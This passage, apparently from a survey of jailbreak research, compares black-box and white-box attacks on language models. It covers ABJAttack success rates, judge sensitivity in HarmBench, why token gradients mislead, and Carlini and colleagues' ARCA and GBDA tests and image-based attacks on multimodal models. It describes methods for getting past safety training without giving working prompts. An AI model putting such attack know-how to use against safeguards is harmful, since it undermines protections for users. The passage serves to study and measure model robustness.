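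Black-box results can vary widely even when the attacker's access stays the same. ABJAttack, for example, uses a second language model, the assistant, to help write its prompts. When Hong and colleagues used it to attack Qwen3-8B with four different assistants, success ranged from 27% to 61%. For 88% of the requests, at least one of the four versions succeeded. An attacker who tried all four and checked the replies could therefore do 61 percentage points better than one who used only the weakest assistant.

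The choice of judge affects the results even more. Hong and colleagues gave saved ABJAttack replies to HarmBench, a classifier that checks a reply against a description of the harmful behaviour. It labelled 3% to 18% of the replies harmful, depending on the assistant, when the description was the original request, and 83% to 94% of the same replies when the description was the attacker's rewritten prompt. The judge used for the main results is given only the reply, and Hong and colleagues have not yet checked its labels against human ones. A difference of a few percentage points between black-box and white-box attacks is small compared with this uncertainty.

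Hong and colleagues also ran the 16 black-box attacks on six models that they could reach only through a service. The average success rate was 26.5%, compared with 36.8% for the same attacks on the five open models. This difference does not measure the effect of access, because the attacks on both groups were black-box and the models differ in size and training. The best attack succeeded on 41.8% of requests to GPT-5.2 and 94% of those to GPT-4.1. Hong and colleagues could not run white-box attacks on these models.

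### Why gradients help less with text

An image attacker can follow the gradient by changing pixels slightly, but a text attacker has to replace one token with another. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient with respect to those numbers is well defined. However, the gradient describes the effect of small changes to the embedding, and another token's embedding may be far away, so the gradient may not accurately predict the effect of replacing the token.

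If e is the current token's embedding, e′ is the replacement's and g is the gradient of the attacker's score, the predicted change in the score is

g · (e′ − e).

This is accurate only if the gradient stays nearly the same all the way from e to e′. Suppose that each embedding is a single number z, the attacker's score is sin(4z), and the vocabulary has tokens only at −1, 0 and 1. At 0 the score is 0 and the gradient is 4. A small step to 0.1 would raise the score to 0.39, close to the predicted 0.4, but no token exists there. Ranking the tokens by the gradient puts the one at 1 first, though its score is −0.76, and the one at −1 last, though its score is 0.76.

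Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the gradient is not always this misleading, so it can still help an attacker decide which replacements to try first. But an attacker cannot try every possible sequence of tokens, even for short prompts. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens and about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty.

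As Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, the attacker also has no single output to aim for, because many different replies would count as harmful. Attackers therefore pursue a simpler goal that usually leads to a harmful reply, so they may miss prompts that would succeed in some other way.

Carlini and colleagues tested two white-box text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a model trained to avoid toxic replies. The attacks could change up to 30 tokens and had to make the model produce a particular toxic phrase. ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%.

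Attacks on models that also accept images succeeded every time when they changed the image instead of the text. The tests covered four such models, including two versions of Mini GPT-4, which uses Vicuna to write its replies. Ordinary projected gradient descent works on images because pixels can change almost continuously. The attacks had no fixed perturbation budget, but the changes they needed were small.

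These results prove that some inputs make the language model produce toxic replies, but not that an attacker can write those inputs as text. An image enters the model as lists of numbers similar to token embeddings, but these lists don't have to match any token in the vocabulary. The true vulnerability was therefore 100% for these image attacks and remained unknown for text. The white-box attack on compiled code had a similar difficulty matching real instructions.

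### Attacks on problems with known solutions

ARCA's 8% success rate on Vicuna could mean either that few successful prompts exist or that ARCA is bad at finding them. To tell which, Carlini and colleagues built test problems for which they already knew a solution.

The researchers took short passages from Wikipedia and checked which token GPT-2 would write next. After "Barack", for example, the model almost always writes "Obama". They then put many token sequences in front of each passage, sampling up to a million at random when there were too many to try, and looked for rare cases in which the next token changed. If the earlier text has opened a bracket just before "Barack", the model may close the bracket instead. An attack passes the test if it finds any sequence that produces the chosen rare token. The outputs don't have to be harmful, because the test measures only how well the attack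 searches.

The problems let the attacker choose 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. Carlini and colleagues then made the task easier by allowing more tokens than the known solution used. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as in the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
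| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% by design, because it was used to produce the test problems. The true vulnerability, V, is therefore 100% on this test, and ARCA scored 88.9 points lower even though it had access to the weights. White-box attack rates also understated V for image classifiers, but the gap was much smaller in the small networks that classify digits, for which researchers know the exact value.

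Brute force needs only the model's output, so a black-box attacker could use it too. Carlini and colleagues chose target tokens that appear after about one random sequence in a million. If the attempts are independent, a million queries will find a solution about 63% of the time, and five million about 99% of the time. On these problems, a black-box attacker who can make that many queries would do far better than ARCA, which uses the model's weights.

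An attack can succeed often on one task and still search poorly in general. ARCA made GPT-2 produce the chosen toxic phrase in 84% of cases when the attack's tokens came after the user's question, but it solved only 11.1% of the test problems on the same model. Its failure on Vicuna is therefore poor evidence that Vicuna resists attack. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would make aligned models produce harmful replies, and the success rates of IFSJ and GPTFUZZER on newer models support this.

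The test covers only problems that random search can solve. If one sequence in 10¹² worked, a billion random queries would find it only about 0.1% of the time, and researchers would have no known solution to test an attack against. Gradients might be more useful on such problems, or just as unreliable. Carlini and colleagues also ran the test only on GPT-2 and with attacks available by 2023, so the 88.9-point shortfall doesn't apply to newer attacks such as IFSJ.
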